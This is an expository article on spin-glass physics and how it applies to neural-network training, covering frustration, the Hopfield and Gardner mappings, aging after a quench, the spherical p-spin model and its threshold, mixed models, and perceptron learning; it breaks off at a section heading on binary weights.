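# Glassy Dynamics and Slow Training in Spin-Glass Models of Neural Networks

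## Background: spin glasses, energy landscapes and network training

A spin glass is a magnet whose elementary moments (spins) interact with random and conflicting signs, so no arrangement of the spins satisfies every interaction. After sudden cooling, it relaxes ever more slowly and stays above its lowest energy for as long as anyone can observe it. Since the early 1980s, physicists have applied the theory of these materials to artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units (neurons) joined by adjustable numbers (weights). To train a network, a computer changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In both cases, a very large number of variables moves downhill on an irregular surface, so one might expect training to stall as the magnet does. Whether it should depends on which parts of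 a network correspond to the spins and on what makes a glass slow.

### Frustration and the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model

In the simplest models a spin $s_i$ takes the value +1 or −1. Two spins joined by a coupling $J_{12}$ contribute $-J_{12}s_1s_2$ to the energy, so a positive coupling lowers the energy when the spins are equal and a negative one lowers it when they differ. Three spins with $J_{12}=J_{23}=+1$ and $J_{13}=-1$ cannot satisfy all three couplings, because if the first and third spins both equal the second, they equal each other, which violates the negative coupling. Of the eight arrangements, six violate one coupling and have energy −1, and two violate all three and have energy +3. Physicists call this conflict frustration. A triangle with three positive couplings has no such conflict, and its lowest energy is −3, which it reaches in two arrangements. Frustration therefore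 raises the lowest energy here from −3 to −1 and increases the number of arrangements that attain it from two to six.

Two papers of 1975 launched the theory, as *50 years of spin glass theory* (2025) recounts. Edwards and Anderson placed random couplings on a regular lattice. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick (1975), in *Solvable model of a spin-glass*, let every spin interact with every other. Their energy for $N$ spins, in the notation of Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, is

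$$E(\mathbf{s}) = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j ,$$

where each $J_{ij}$ is an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance $1/N$. (The factor $1/N$ keeps the total energy proportional to the number of spins.) Positive and negative signs are equally likely, so half of all triangles in the model are frustrated. The modeller draws the couplings once and holds them fixed while the spins move. Randomness of this kind, settled before the dynamics starts, goes by the name of quenched disorder.

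At temperature $T$ a system in equilibrium visits an arrangement with probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. When $T$ is high, the energy hardly matters and the spins wander everywhere. Below $T=1$, in the units of this model, the likely arrangements break up into many separate valleys. The landscape also contains a great many metastable states, arrangements whose energy no single spin flip can lower although much lower energies exist elsewhere. To compare two arrangements $a$ and $b$ of the same magnet, physicists use the overlap

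$$q_{ab} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_i^a s_i^b ,$$

which is 1 for identical arrangements and near 0 for unrelated ones.

Gardner, Derrida and Mottishaw (1987), in *Zero temperature parallel dynamics for infinite range spin glasses and neural networks*, measured how metastable states affect the dynamics. They simulated samples of 25 to 400 spins at zero temperature, simultaneously setting each spin to the sign of the total force on it at every step. Extrapolated to infinitely many spins, the overlap between the starting and final arrangements levelled off at about 0.23, whereas it would have gone to zero if the spins had lost all trace of where they started. Two runs from almost identical starts also seemed to end a finite distance apart, so the final arrangement depends sensitively on the starting one.

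### Two ways to turn a network into a spin glass

The first influential link to neural networks came from Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*. Hopfield wanted a memory that could recover a whole item from a fragment. In the model the neurons are the spins: each is either firing or silent, and it switches according to the weighted sum of the signals from the others. The weights come from a fixed recipe. In the ±1 notation that Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used for the same model, the recipe for storing $p$ patterns $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^p$ is

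$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{p}\xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu .$$

When the weights are symmetric, each switch of a neuron lowers an energy of the spin-glass form or leaves it unchanged, so the network settles into a nearby minimum. The rule for setting the weights puts minima at or close to the stored patterns. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 neurons and five patterns, about 85 percent of random starts ended in a stored pattern and about 10 percent in stable states with no obvious meaning. Recall broke down beyond roughly 0.15 patterns per neuron.

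Amit and colleagues then solved the Hopfield model for large networks and found a storage limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron. Just below this limit, the network still recalls a pattern with only about 1.5 percent of the neurons wrong, and barriers whose height grows in proportion to $N$ surround the recalled state. Above about 0.05 patterns per neuron, spin-glass states unrelated to any pattern have lower energy than the recall states. The model still works as a memory because the system gets trapped in the recall states.

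Meanwhile Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, had taken the physics well outside magnetism. They treated the cost in any optimisation problem as an energy: the length of a salesman's tour through several thousand cities, or the quality of a computer's wiring. Their method, simulated annealing, proposes random changes, accepts every change that lowers the cost, and accepts a change that raises it by $\Delta E$ with probability

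$$P = e^{-\Delta E/T},$$

while the user slowly lowers the artificial temperature $T$. Early on, the search can climb out of poor minima; later it settles.

The error of a neural network is also a cost, and in work of 1987 and 1988 Elizabeth Gardner asked how many settings of the weights achieve zero error. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, written as a tribute to Gardner, states the change of roles plainly. The weights become the moving variables, and the patterns, fixed and random, become the quenched disorder. For one neuron with $N$ incoming weights $J_j$, a pattern $\mu$ has the stability

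$$\Delta_\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_j J_j\,\xi_j^\mu ,$$

where the sign of the desired output is already multiplied into $\xi_j^\mu$. The neuron answers correctly when $\Delta_\mu$ is positive. The energy, which Gardner introduced with Bernard Derrida, is the number of patterns whose stability falls below a chosen margin. Frustration returns in a new form, because a change of weights that corrects one pattern may spoil another.

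Only this weights-as-spins mapping describes training, so a poor minimum in it is a failed training run. In the neurons-as-spins mapping, the weights are fixed while the network recalls a stored pattern, and a poor minimum is a false memory. Gardner's calculation counts the weight settings that work, but determining whether any procedure that starts from random weights will find one requires studying the dynamics.

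The two mappings are still easy to confuse because recent papers treat neurons as spins in trained networks. Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, proved that a network with random initial weights becomes a layered Sherrington-Kirkpatrick glass when its neurons are read as spins, and found numerically that training on images of handwritten digits quickly destroys this glass. Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, used overlaps between sampled neuron states as a fingerprint of an individual network, and noted that existing spin-glass studies typically treat the weights as spins. The glass that Barney and colleagues saw disappear is a property of the neurons with the weights held fixed, and neither paper's result bears on whether the weights themselves move like a glass.

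### The dictionary and its loose entries

The comparison between glasses and training is based on correspondences that Marco Baity-Jesi and colleagues spelled out in *Comparing Dynamics* (2018). The table lists them, adds the overlap, and gives the main reason for caution about each.

| Spin glass | Network in training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Training loss | Frustration keeps some interactions of a glass unsatisfied; a large enough network can fit every example |
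| Spins | Weights | Weights vary continuously and often without bound |
| Couplings (quenched disorder) | Training data | Couplings are independent random numbers; images and text have structure |
| Temperature | Noise of the training algorithm | The noise varies with position and direction |
| Quench: sudden cooling from a random state | Training from random initial weights | Engineers often change the step size, and so the noise, during the run |
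| Overlap of two arrangements | Normalised inner product of two weight vectors | Swapping hidden neurons changes the weights but not what the network computes |

The entry for temperature needs the most care. Physicists usually model a quench with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent plus random noise:

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w_i} + \sqrt{2T}\,\zeta_i(t).$$

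Here $\mathcal L$ is the energy or loss, and the $\zeta_i$ are independent white noises of unit strength. The noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point. Given enough time, the system reaches equilibrium, where the probability of each state is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal L/T}$. At $T=0$ the noise vanishes and only the descent remains.

Engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent instead, which estimates the slope of the loss at each step from a small random batch of examples. The estimate fluctuates from batch to batch, and the fluctuation acts as noise. For a small step size $\eta$ and batches of $B$ examples, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the approximation

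$$d\theta = -\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)\,d\tau + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{B}}\;\Sigma(\theta)^{1/2}\,dW_\tau ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $W_\tau$ is Brownian motion and $\Sigma(\theta)$ is the covariance of the slopes computed from single examples. If $\Sigma$ were the same in all directions and at all points, say $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, this would be Langevin dynamics with temperature $T=\eta\sigma^2/2B$. That is why *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) can use the ratio of step size to batch size as a temperature axis. It is also why *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics* (2026) can liken the common practice of shrinking the step size during training to simulated annealing.

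But $\Sigma$ is not constant. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), in many large networks the noise lines up with the curvature of the loss, so it is strong along steep directions and weak along flat ones. It can also have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its strength changes too. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, both the training noise and the sharpness of the landscape decrease with training. The noise vanishes where the network fits every example exactly and each example's slope is zero, because all batches then give the same gradient. In training, both the disorder and the noise come from the data, whereas in a laboratory the heat bath is separate from the couplings. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics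 in deep neural networks*, avoided this difficulty by training with real Langevin noise, but few engineers use that algorithm.

### How to measure slowness

A falling loss curve shows how fast the loss drops and little about how the weights move. Physicists therefore also compare the system with itself at two times. They let it run for a waiting time $t_w$ after the quench, record the configuration, and then follow its departure from that record over a further time $t$. For a network with $M$ weights, the two-time mean-square displacement that Baity-Jesi and colleagues measured is

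$$\Delta(t_w,t_w+t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[w_i(t_w)-w_i(t_w+t)\bigr]^2 .$$

For ±1 spins the same quantity equals $2(1-q)$, with $q$ the overlap between the two times, so it carries the same information.

In equilibrium the starting moment of the measurement is irrelevant and $\Delta$ depends on $t$ alone. After a quench to low temperature, many disordered systems behave differently: the longer they have already run, the longer they take to move a given distance. This is aging. In its simplest form one can write it as

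$$\Delta(t_w,t_w+t) \approx F\!\left(\frac{t}{\tau(t_w)}\right), \qquad \tau \text{ growing with } t_w .$$

If $\tau$ were equal to $t_w$, for example, a system that had run for a hundred steps would need about a hundred more to move appreciably, and one that had run for a million would need about another million. Such a system has no single relaxation time.

### Climbing barriers and running out of descent

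Aging shows that a system is slowing down without showing why, and two quite different mechanisms produce it.

A familiar cause of slow dynamics is trapping, in which the system sits in an energy valley and must climb a barrier of height $\Delta E$ to leave. At temperature $T$, the escape time is proportional to $e^{\Delta E/T}$. If barriers grow in proportion to the number of variables, as those around the memories of a Hopfield network do, escape times grow exponentially with system size. Escape takes much longer at lower temperatures, and at zero temperature the system never leaves.

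In the less familiar mechanism, the system slows down even though it only moves downhill. In a space of very many dimensions, nearly all the volume of a region lies close to its surface. In a ball of 1,000 dimensions, for example, more than 99.99 percent of the volume lies in the outermost hundredth of the radius. A random starting point is therefore almost certain to lie near the border between two basins of attraction, and *Out of equilibrium dynamics in spin-glasses and other glassy systems* concludes that a very large system stays near that border for any finite time without reaching a minimum. Some direction always leads downhill, but the number of such directions keeps shrinking. *High-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) describes the same process through saddles, points where the slope is zero and the surface curves down in some directions and up in the others. As the energy falls,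 the system meets saddles with fewer and fewer downward directions, and each takes longer to leave, so the system can slow down without being trapped in a local minimum.

Jorge Kurchan and Laurent Laloux, in *Phase space geometry and slow dynamics*, isolated this geometric effect by choosing systems that slow down even near zero temperature, where barrier crossing cannot be the cause. They warned that one- or two-dimensional sketches of a landscape mislead. After a quench, an ordinary ferromagnet relaxes slowly as some patches of aligned spins grow and others shrink. But because it has no frustration and only two lowest states, a sketch shows just a ball rolling into one of two wells. They also acknowledged that a rival picture, in which the system hops between traps, gives excellent results for spin glasses, so the geometric effect alone does not explain slow dynamics in real materials.

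The two mechanisms call for different tests because barrier crossing depends steeply on temperature, while a shortage of downhill directions hardly does. Such a shortage can also be seen in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose negative eigenvalues correspond to the remaining downhill directions and become fewer as the system ages. Baity-Jesi and colleagues explain that, in fully connected glass models, the slow descent after a quench takes place on times that do not diverge with the number of variables, while barrier crossing begins only on times that grow exponentially with that number and are too long for simulations of large systems to reach.

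Either mechanism should make training difficult. A fully connected glass with between ten thousand and ten million variables, as many as a modest network has weights, would need an exponentially long time to reach the bottom of its landscape. Yet large networks, started from random weights and trained with little more than gradient descent, routinely reach a training loss close to zero. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024) presents the puzzle as a contrast with the Hopfield network, which does get stuck in high-lying minima. That comparison mixes the two mappings, since a Hopfield network gets stuck in the space of its neurons and training takes place in the space of the weights. Treating the weights as the spins makes the puzzle clearer. A large network may well have weights that fit all its data, but this does not explain why training finds them,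 because a glass also has a lowest state and a quench does not reach it.

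## How a spin glass slows down after sudden cooling

The spherical p-spin model, which Crisanti and Sommers analysed in 1992, has since become the standard simple model of a glass. Some authors also use it as a stand-in for the loss of a deep network. Physicists can calculate where a quench ends in this model and how slowly it gets there. Its relaxation is easier to solve than that of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, and it helps identify which features of slow dynamics come from the shape of the landscape.

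### The spherical p-spin model

Spins in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model interact in pairs. Here they interact in groups of $p$, with $p$ at least 3, and the energy is

$$E(\mathbf{s}) = -\sum_{1\le i_1<\dots<i_p\le N} J_{i_1\dots i_p}\prod_{k=1}^{p} s_{i_k}.$$

The couplings are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance $p!/(2N^{p-1})$. The spins are real numbers, subject only to the spherical constraint $\sum_i s_i^2 = N$, so a configuration is a point on a sphere in $N$ dimensions. It can move downhill continuously, as the weights of a network do.

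Two configurations with overlap $q$ have energies whose covariance is $\tfrac{N}{2}q^p$. For $p=3$, an overlap of one half gives a correlation of only one eighth between the two energies, so the correlation falls quickly as configurations move apart. For $p=2$, the energy is a quadratic form, and its only stationary points on the sphere are the $2N$ points that lie along the eigenvectors of the coupling matrix, two opposite points for each eigenvector. For $p\ge 3$, the number of stationary points grows exponentially with $N$.

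The Langevin equation on the sphere needs one extra term:

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial s_i} - \mu(t)\,s_i + \sqrt{2T}\,\zeta_i(t).$$

The new middle term pulls the configuration back to the sphere, with a strength $\mu(t)$ that the constraint determines at every moment.

Every term of the energy contains $p$ spins, so multiplying all the spins by a factor $a$ multiplies the energy by $a^p$. Therefore $\sum_i s_i\,\partial E/\partial s_i = pE$, and at zero temperature $\mu$ equals $-p$ times the energy per spin. Pacco (2025) stresses in *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* that much of what makes this model tractable depends on that identity.

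### From N spins to two functions of time

A sample with 1,000 spins and $p=3$ has about 166 million couplings, and following each spin through them would reveal little. Sompolinsky and Zippelius, in papers of 1981 and 1982, began a different approach: average over the couplings and follow a few collective quantities. Its modern form is dynamical mean-field theory. Each spin feels an enormous number of weak influences, and their sum behaves like a random force with Gaussian statistics. To derive the theory one writes down the probability of an entire trajectory and averages it over the couplings. For large $N$ the average splits into $N$ copies of a problem with a single spin $s(t)$:

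$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\mu(t)s(t) + \frac{p(p-1)}{2}\int_0^t R(t,u)\,C^{p-2}(t,u)\,s(u)\,du + \eta(t).$$

The force $\eta$ is Gaussian, with

$$\langle\eta(t)\eta(u)\rangle = 2T\delta(t-u)+\frac p2 C^{p-1}(t,u).$$

The correlation $C(t,t')$ is the overlap between the system's states at times $t$ and $t'$. The response $R(t,t')$ measures how far a small push at an earlier time $t'$ has moved a spin by time $t$.

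The part of $\eta$ proportional to $T$ comes from the heat bath. The rest comes from the other spins, and because they change slowly, this force stays correlated over long times. The integral is feedback from the spin's own past, since the spin slightly displaced the others at time $u$ and their displacement acts back on it at time $t$. $C$ and $R$ are not known in advance and must agree with the motion that the equation produces.

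Multiplying the single-spin equation by $s(t')$ and averaging yields an equation for $C$, and differentiating it with respect to a small push yields one for $R$. For $t>t'$ they are

$$\frac{\partial C(t,t')}{\partial t} = -\mu(t)C(t,t') + \frac{p(p-1)}{2}\int_0^t R(t,u)C^{p-2}(t,u)C(u,t')\,du + \frac p2\int_0^{t'}C^{p-1}(t,u)R(t',u)\,du,$$

$$\frac{\partial R(t,t')}{\partial t} = -\mu(t)R(t,t') + \frac{p(p-1)}{2}\int_{t'}^t R(t,u)C^{p-2}(t,u)R(u,t')\,du.$$

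For $p=3$ the coefficients are 3 and 3/2. The first term on the right of each equation would, on its own, make the function decay exponentially. The integral after it is the feedback, which opposes the decay. In the equation for $R$ this integral runs only from $t'$ to $t$, because a push has no effect before it happens. The last integral in the equation for $C$ arises because the slow force at time $t$ resembles the slow force at earlier times $u$, to which the spin had already responded by time $t'$. The configurations at $t$ and $t'$ are therefore partly due to similar forces, so they remain correlated.

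The condition $C(t,t)=1$ determines the remaining unknown,

$$\mu(t) = T + \frac{p^2}{2}\int_0^t R(t,u)\,C^{p-1}(t,u)\,du,$$

and the energy per spin is $e(t)=[T-\mu(t)]/p$. The individual couplings have dropped out. For infinitely many spins the equations are exact at any fixed time, and since they involve only the past, a computer can integrate them forward from the quench.

### The transition at temperature 0.612

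In equilibrium, $C$ and $R$ depend only on the elapsed time $\tau=t-t'$, and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem ties them together: $R(\tau)=-\tfrac1T\,dC/d\tau$. One equation for $C(\tau)$ remains. At high temperature its solution falls from 1 to 0. A solution that levels off for ever at some other value $q$ must satisfy $p\,q^{p-1}(1-q)=2T^2q$, which for $p=3$ reduces to

$$q(1-q)=\tfrac23 T^2 .$$

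The left side is at most 1/4, reached at $q=1/2$, so a non-zero $q$ exists only for $T\le\sqrt{3/8}\approx0.612$. Below this temperature, a system that starts in equilibrium never loses its correlation with its starting point.

At temperatures slightly above the transition at 0.612, the condition for levelling off almost holds near $q=1/2$, so the correlation stays near that value for a while before it falls. This delay grows without limit as the temperature approaches the transition, which is called critical slowing down. It differs from aging because the system reaches equilibrium at any fixed temperature above the transition, given enough time. In Pacco's numerical solutions above the transition, the correlation curves collapse onto a single curve as the waiting time increases. Slow relaxation that ends in such a collapse indicates a nearby transition rather than a glass.

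The free energy is smooth at 0.612 and has a singularity only at a lower temperature, about 0.586 for $p=3$. Between the two temperatures, the equilibrium state consists of exponentially many separate pieces. Their combined free energy equals that of the ordinary high-temperature phase, so the difference can be detected only by measuring the motion.

### Aging below the transition

In *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model* (1993), Cugliandolo and Kurchan solved the dynamics after a quench, where the system starts in a random state at a temperature below the transition. Sompolinsky's 1981 theory dealt with times that diverge as $N$ grows, long enough for the system to cross barriers. Cugliandolo and Kurchan instead took $N$ to infinity first and only then considered long times, so their results describe a very large system before it has crossed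 any barrier whose height grows with $N$.

They found two regimes. When $t-t'$ is much smaller than $t$, the system behaves as if it were in equilibrium, and $C$ falls from 1 to a value $q$. When $t-t'$ is comparable with $t$,

$$C(t,t') = q\left(\frac{t'}{t}\right)^{\nu},$$

with an exponent $\nu$ between 0 and 1 that their letter leaves undetermined. For $p=3$ the value of $q$ follows from $q(1-q)^2=T^2/3$. At $T=0.5$ this gives $q\approx0.64$.

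On the sphere the mean-square displacement is $2(1-C)$, so these formulas also describe the displacement curves. At $T=0.5$ the displacement quickly rises to about 0.72 and stays there on a plateau. Later it leaves the plateau and climbs towards 2, the value for unrelated configurations. All waiting times give the same plateau height but different plateau lengths. Setting $t'=t_w$ and $t=t_w+\tau$ turns the formula into

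$$C = q\left(1+\frac{\tau}{t_w}\right)^{-\nu},$$

so the time needed to leave the plateau grows in proportion to the waiting time. In the units of the model this behaviour is already well established at times of about 100.

For any waiting time, the correlation eventually falls to zero. The system eventually leaves any region of the sphere it enters, although it appears stuck at any given age. This behavior is called weak ergodicity breaking.

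In the slow regime, the response is also weaker than the fluctuation-dissipation theorem requires, by the factor $x=(p-2)(1-q)/q$. This can be read as a higher effective temperature $T/x$ for the slow motions. For $p=3$ and $T=0.5$, $T/x$ is about 0.88, well above both the bath temperature and the transition temperature, so only the fast motions have cooled. As the system ages, the influence of any single past moment fades, but the stretch of past that matters lengthens in proportion. The total influence of the past therefore stays finite, which is why the speed of the slow motions depends on the system's age.

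The equations also give the final energy per spin, which tends to $-\sqrt{2(p-1)/p}$ as the quench temperature goes to zero. For $p=3$, this limit is $-1.155$. The energy landscape shows why this value is special.

### Counting the stationary points

The Kac-Rice formula counts the points where the slope vanishes:

$$\mathcal N = \int d\mathbf{s}\;\delta\bigl(\nabla E(\mathbf{s})\bigr)\,\bigl|\det H(\mathbf{s})\bigr| ,$$

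where the gradient and the Hessian $H$ refer to motion on the sphere. The delta function picks out the stationary points but weights them by how sharply the slope changes around them. The determinant cancels that weight, so that each point counts once. Kent-Dobias (2026), in *Stationary point complexity via minimal supersymmetry breaking*, explains why nobody can drop the absolute value, although it makes the calculation hard. Without it a point counts as $+1$ or $-1$ according to whether its Hessian has an even or odd number of negative eigenvalues, and the total depends only on the shape of the space. On a sphere it is 0 or 2 for any smooth landscape with isolated, non-degenerate stationary points.

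A second delta function restricts the count to a given energy per spin $e$. This count grows as $\exp[N\Sigma(e)]$, where $\Sigma$ is called the complexity. In some models, a few rare samples with enormous counts pull the average over couplings above the typical count. But Pacco notes that in the pure p-spin model, the average and typical counts have the same exponent.

The Hessian tells minima from saddles. At a stationary point it is a large random symmetric matrix plus $\mu$ times the identity. The eigenvalues of such a random matrix fill a semicircle. Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*, derive this by treating the eigenvalues as particles that repel one another in a bowl; the density that balances repulsion against confinement is a semicircle with sharp edges. For $p=3$ its radius is $2\sqrt3\approx3.46$ and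 its centre lies at $\mu=-3e$. The lowest eigenvalues therefore sit at

$$\lambda_{\min} = -3e-2\sqrt3 .$$

Lowering the energy shifts the semicircle to the right without changing its shape. The table lists values computed for $p=3$ from the complexity formula in Pacco's thesis and the semicircle law.

| Energy per spin | Complexity $\Sigma$ | Negative eigenvalues at a typical stationary point |
|---|---|---|
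| 0 | 0.347 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 0.284 | 23% |
| −1.0 | 0.097 | 2.9% |
| −1.1 | 0.044 | 0.6% |
| −1.155 (threshold) | 0.013 | none; the lowest eigenvalues touch zero |
| −1.172 (lowest energy) | 0 | none; the lowest eigenvalues are about 0.05 |

The threshold energy is the level at which the edge of the semicircle reaches zero, $e_{\rm th}=-2/\sqrt3\approx-1.155$. Cugliandolo and Kurchan's solution approaches this same energy. Nearly all stationary points are saddles above the threshold and minima below it. Exponentially many saddles with a few downhill directions still exist below the threshold, but the minima outnumber them exponentially.

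For 1,000 spins, the complexity implies something like $10^{150}$ stationary points near energy zero and, very roughly, half a million near the threshold. The complexity vanishes at the lowest energy, near $-1.172$. For $p=3$, a quench to zero temperature therefore ends only about 1.5 percent above the lowest energy.

### Why the descent stops at the threshold

Near its edge a semicircle rises like a square root. The share of negative eigenvalues at a small height $\epsilon$ above the threshold is the area under that edge, which is proportional to $\epsilon^{3/2}$. Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAMITE*, draw a law of relaxation from this. At late times the system is almost always close to some stationary point, where the force nearly vanishes, and the time it needs to go further down is inversely proportional to the share of downhill directions. That makes $t\propto\epsilon^{-3/2}$,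 or

$$e(t)-e_{\rm th}\propto t^{-2/3}.$$

Reducing the excess energy by a factor of ten takes about 32 times as long. The argument is loose because it treats the system as wandering at random, although there is no noise at zero temperature. But when Lang and colleagues integrated the exact equations for $p=3$ after a quench from infinite temperature to zero, the exponent converged to 2/3 with high accuracy.

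This quantifies Kurchan and Laloux's 1996 geometric picture, in which a very large system stays near the borders between basins while its downhill directions run out. At energy $-1.1$, a typical stationary point of a system with a million spins still has about 6,000 downhill directions.

To go below the threshold, the system would have to cross barriers. Cugliandolo and Kurchan describe the barriers around the minima below the threshold as proportional to $N$ and shrinking to zero at the threshold. If a barrier were only 0.01 per spin, a system of 10,000 spins at $T=0.5$ would take a time of order $e^{200}$ to escape. With a few dozen spins, however, escape can be as quick as the descent itself, so small simulations cannot cleanly separate escape from descent.

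In the pure model, simulated annealing has no advantage over a sudden quench on time scales that stay finite as $N$ grows. If the system first reaches equilibrium at any temperature above 0.612 and then descends at zero temperature, it ends at the same threshold and loses all correlation with its starting point. Starting from equilibrium below 0.612 would lead to a lower energy, but annealing cannot reach equilibrium there on these time scales.

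### Mixed models and the importance of the start

*Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape* (Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2019) showed that part of this picture holds only for the pure model. For two decades, many physicists had thought the picture applied to a whole class of glasses. The paper studies mixed models, whose energy is a sum of terms involving different numbers of spins. Its main example gives equal weight to three-spin and four-spin terms.

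With this addition, the energy of a stationary point no longer determines its curvature. The energy per spin is $e_3+e_4$, where $e_3$ and $e_4$ are the contributions of the two terms, while the shift of the Hessian at a stationary point is $\mu=-(3e_3+4e_4)$. Two stationary points with the same energy can divide it differently between the terms and so have different curvature. Minima and saddles therefore coexist at the same energy, and marginal minima, whose lowest eigenvalues touch zero, occupy a range of energies. One can still define a threshold as the energy at which marginal points become the dominant kind, $-71/42\approx-1.690$ in this example, but it no longer cleanly separates saddles from minima.

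Folena and colleagues then let the system reach equilibrium at a chosen temperature, switched the noise off, and integrated the mean-field equations for gradient descent up to a time of 2,500. The equilibrium dynamics of this model freezes at a temperature of 0.805. From starting temperatures above about 1, the energy seemed to approach the threshold as a power law with exponent $0.66\pm0.01$, much as in the pure model. From lower starting temperatures, still above 0.805, the energy went below the threshold, which never happened in the same calculation for the pure 3-spin model. A time of 2,500 is too short to determine the final energy, but gradient descent can only lower the energy, so a system that has passed the threshold cannot return to it. They extended the result to small positive temperatures with a similar argument for the free energy.

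In an approximate solution, this effect begins at a starting temperature of about 0.91. Folena and colleagues could not determine whether the onset is a true transition or a gradual change. When the system starts below this temperature, it still ages and approaches marginal minima, but these minima are deeper, and the system appears to keep some correlation with its starting point. The descent becomes fast and ends in a stable minimum, without aging, only when the starting temperature is below about 0.798.

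Simulated glass-forming liquids show a similar dependence on the starting temperature, which physicists had attributed to barrier crossing. In the mixed model, descent alone produces this dependence, so a lower final energy after a better start is not evidence that a system has crossed barriers. Slow cooling and careful initialisation also help somewhat in the mixed model, although they are useless in the pure model. This difference matters for the comparison with networks because a training loss is not generally a homogeneous function of the weights, so there is no reason to expect the pure model's special identity to hold.

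### What longer calculations found

The main weakness of the 2019 work was its short time span. Direct integration must store $C$ and $R$ for every pair of times, so memory grows as the square of the final time and computation as the cube. Earlier shortcuts that lengthened the time step were unstable for mixed models. In 2025, separate papers by Citro and Ricci-Tersenghi and by Lang, Sachdev and Diehl extended the integration to times of order $10^7$. Lang and colleagues' 2026 solver uses a fixed grid in the ratio $t'/t$, fine where the functions change quickly and coarse elsewhere, and discards stored time points whose removal barely affects the result.

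The long integrations confirm the 1993 solution for the pure model, including the constant effective temperature of the slow motions, but mixed models behave differently. After a quench from infinite temperature, a mixture of 3-spin and 9-spin terms first relaxes roughly as $t^{-1/2}$ and then more slowly, so fitting a run that stopped during the first stage would give the wrong law. The system also never completely loses its correlation with its past, and its later motion stays inside a shrinking part of the sphere. Lang and colleagues call this strong ergodicity breaking, in contrast to the weak kind that Cugliandolo and Kurchan assumed.

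These results go further than those of Folena and colleagues, who found that the system forgot its starting state when it started above the onset temperature and remembered it when it started below. Pacco, reviewing later integrations, concludes that the memory persists for every starting temperature above the point where descent becomes fast, and that the transition temperature of the equilibrium dynamics plays no special role. If so, quenches from hot starts only appeared to return to the threshold because the times studied were short. For some mixtures, a quench also cannot end at the threshold from any start, because the threshold formula gives an energy below the lowest that any known type of algorithm can reach in a time growing as a power of the system size.

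So far, the old picture still holds in that descent from a random or hot start approaches marginal minima, where the downhill directions have just run out. Nobody can yet predict which marginal minima it will approach. Folena and colleagues tried counting only those that have a given overlap with the starting configuration. The count had the right trend, but the minima it selected did not match those that the dynamics approached. The surroundings of the minima do not show which ones descent will reach either. According to work that Pacco reviews, marginal minima lie arbitrarily close together, with low barriers between them, only at the threshold. Elsewhere they are isolated from one another, yet descent still reaches them. Lang and colleagues leave even the decay exponent of the mixed models to future work.

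## The view that learning freezes: networks with binary weights

The case that learning is glassy rests mainly on a network of a single neuron whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Gardner's weights-as-spins mapping applies to it directly, and physicists have worked out its dynamics with the same dynamical mean-field theory that solved the p-spin model. The same neuron learns quickly with continuous weights, so comparing the two isolates the effect of restricting the weights to two values.

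### The easy case: continuous weights

A perceptron is a single neuron that answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose it has $N$ weights $w_i$ and must learn $P$ random patterns, each with a randomly chosen answer. The ratio $\alpha=P/N$ is the constraint density. A pattern's stability is the scaled weighted sum multiplied by the desired answer. As before, the neuron has learned a pattern when that pattern's stability is positive.

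Multiplying all the weights by a positive number changes no answer, so one can fix $\sum_i w_i^2=N$. The storage capacity is the largest constraint density at which suitable weights still exist. In the form that Horner and Bethge (1997), in *Bounds on learning in polynomial time*, give it, Gardner's result for patterns that must all clear a margin $\kappa$ is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_c(\kappa)}=\int_{-\infty}^{\kappa}\frac{dh}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(\kappa-h)^2e^{-h^2/2}.$$

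At zero margin the integral is one half, so the capacity is 2. A margin of 1 reduces it to 0.52. Cover had obtained the value 2 in 1965 by counting the regions formed when random planes through the origin cut the space of weights.

Each pattern allows one half of the sphere of weights, and the overlap of many such halves is a single connected region without holes or inlets. A learner that keeps correcting its mistakes therefore cannot get caught between separate groups of solutions. Horner and Bethge used a rule that goes through the patterns in turn and, whenever one falls short of the margin, moves the weights towards it in proportion to the shortfall. In their simulations the median number of passes through the data was

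$$t_{\rm med}\approx\frac{5.5}{2-\alpha},$$

which gives 11 passes at $\alpha=1.5$ and 55 at $\alpha=1.9$. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. One pass takes of the order of $N^2$ operations, so the total time is polynomial in $N$ at any density below 2. Learning does become very slow near capacity, but not because the weights get trapped, even temporarily. The region of solutions stays in one piece and merely shrinks as the density approaches 2, and the learning time diverges there. This is critical slowing down without a glass.

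### A capacity of 0.833

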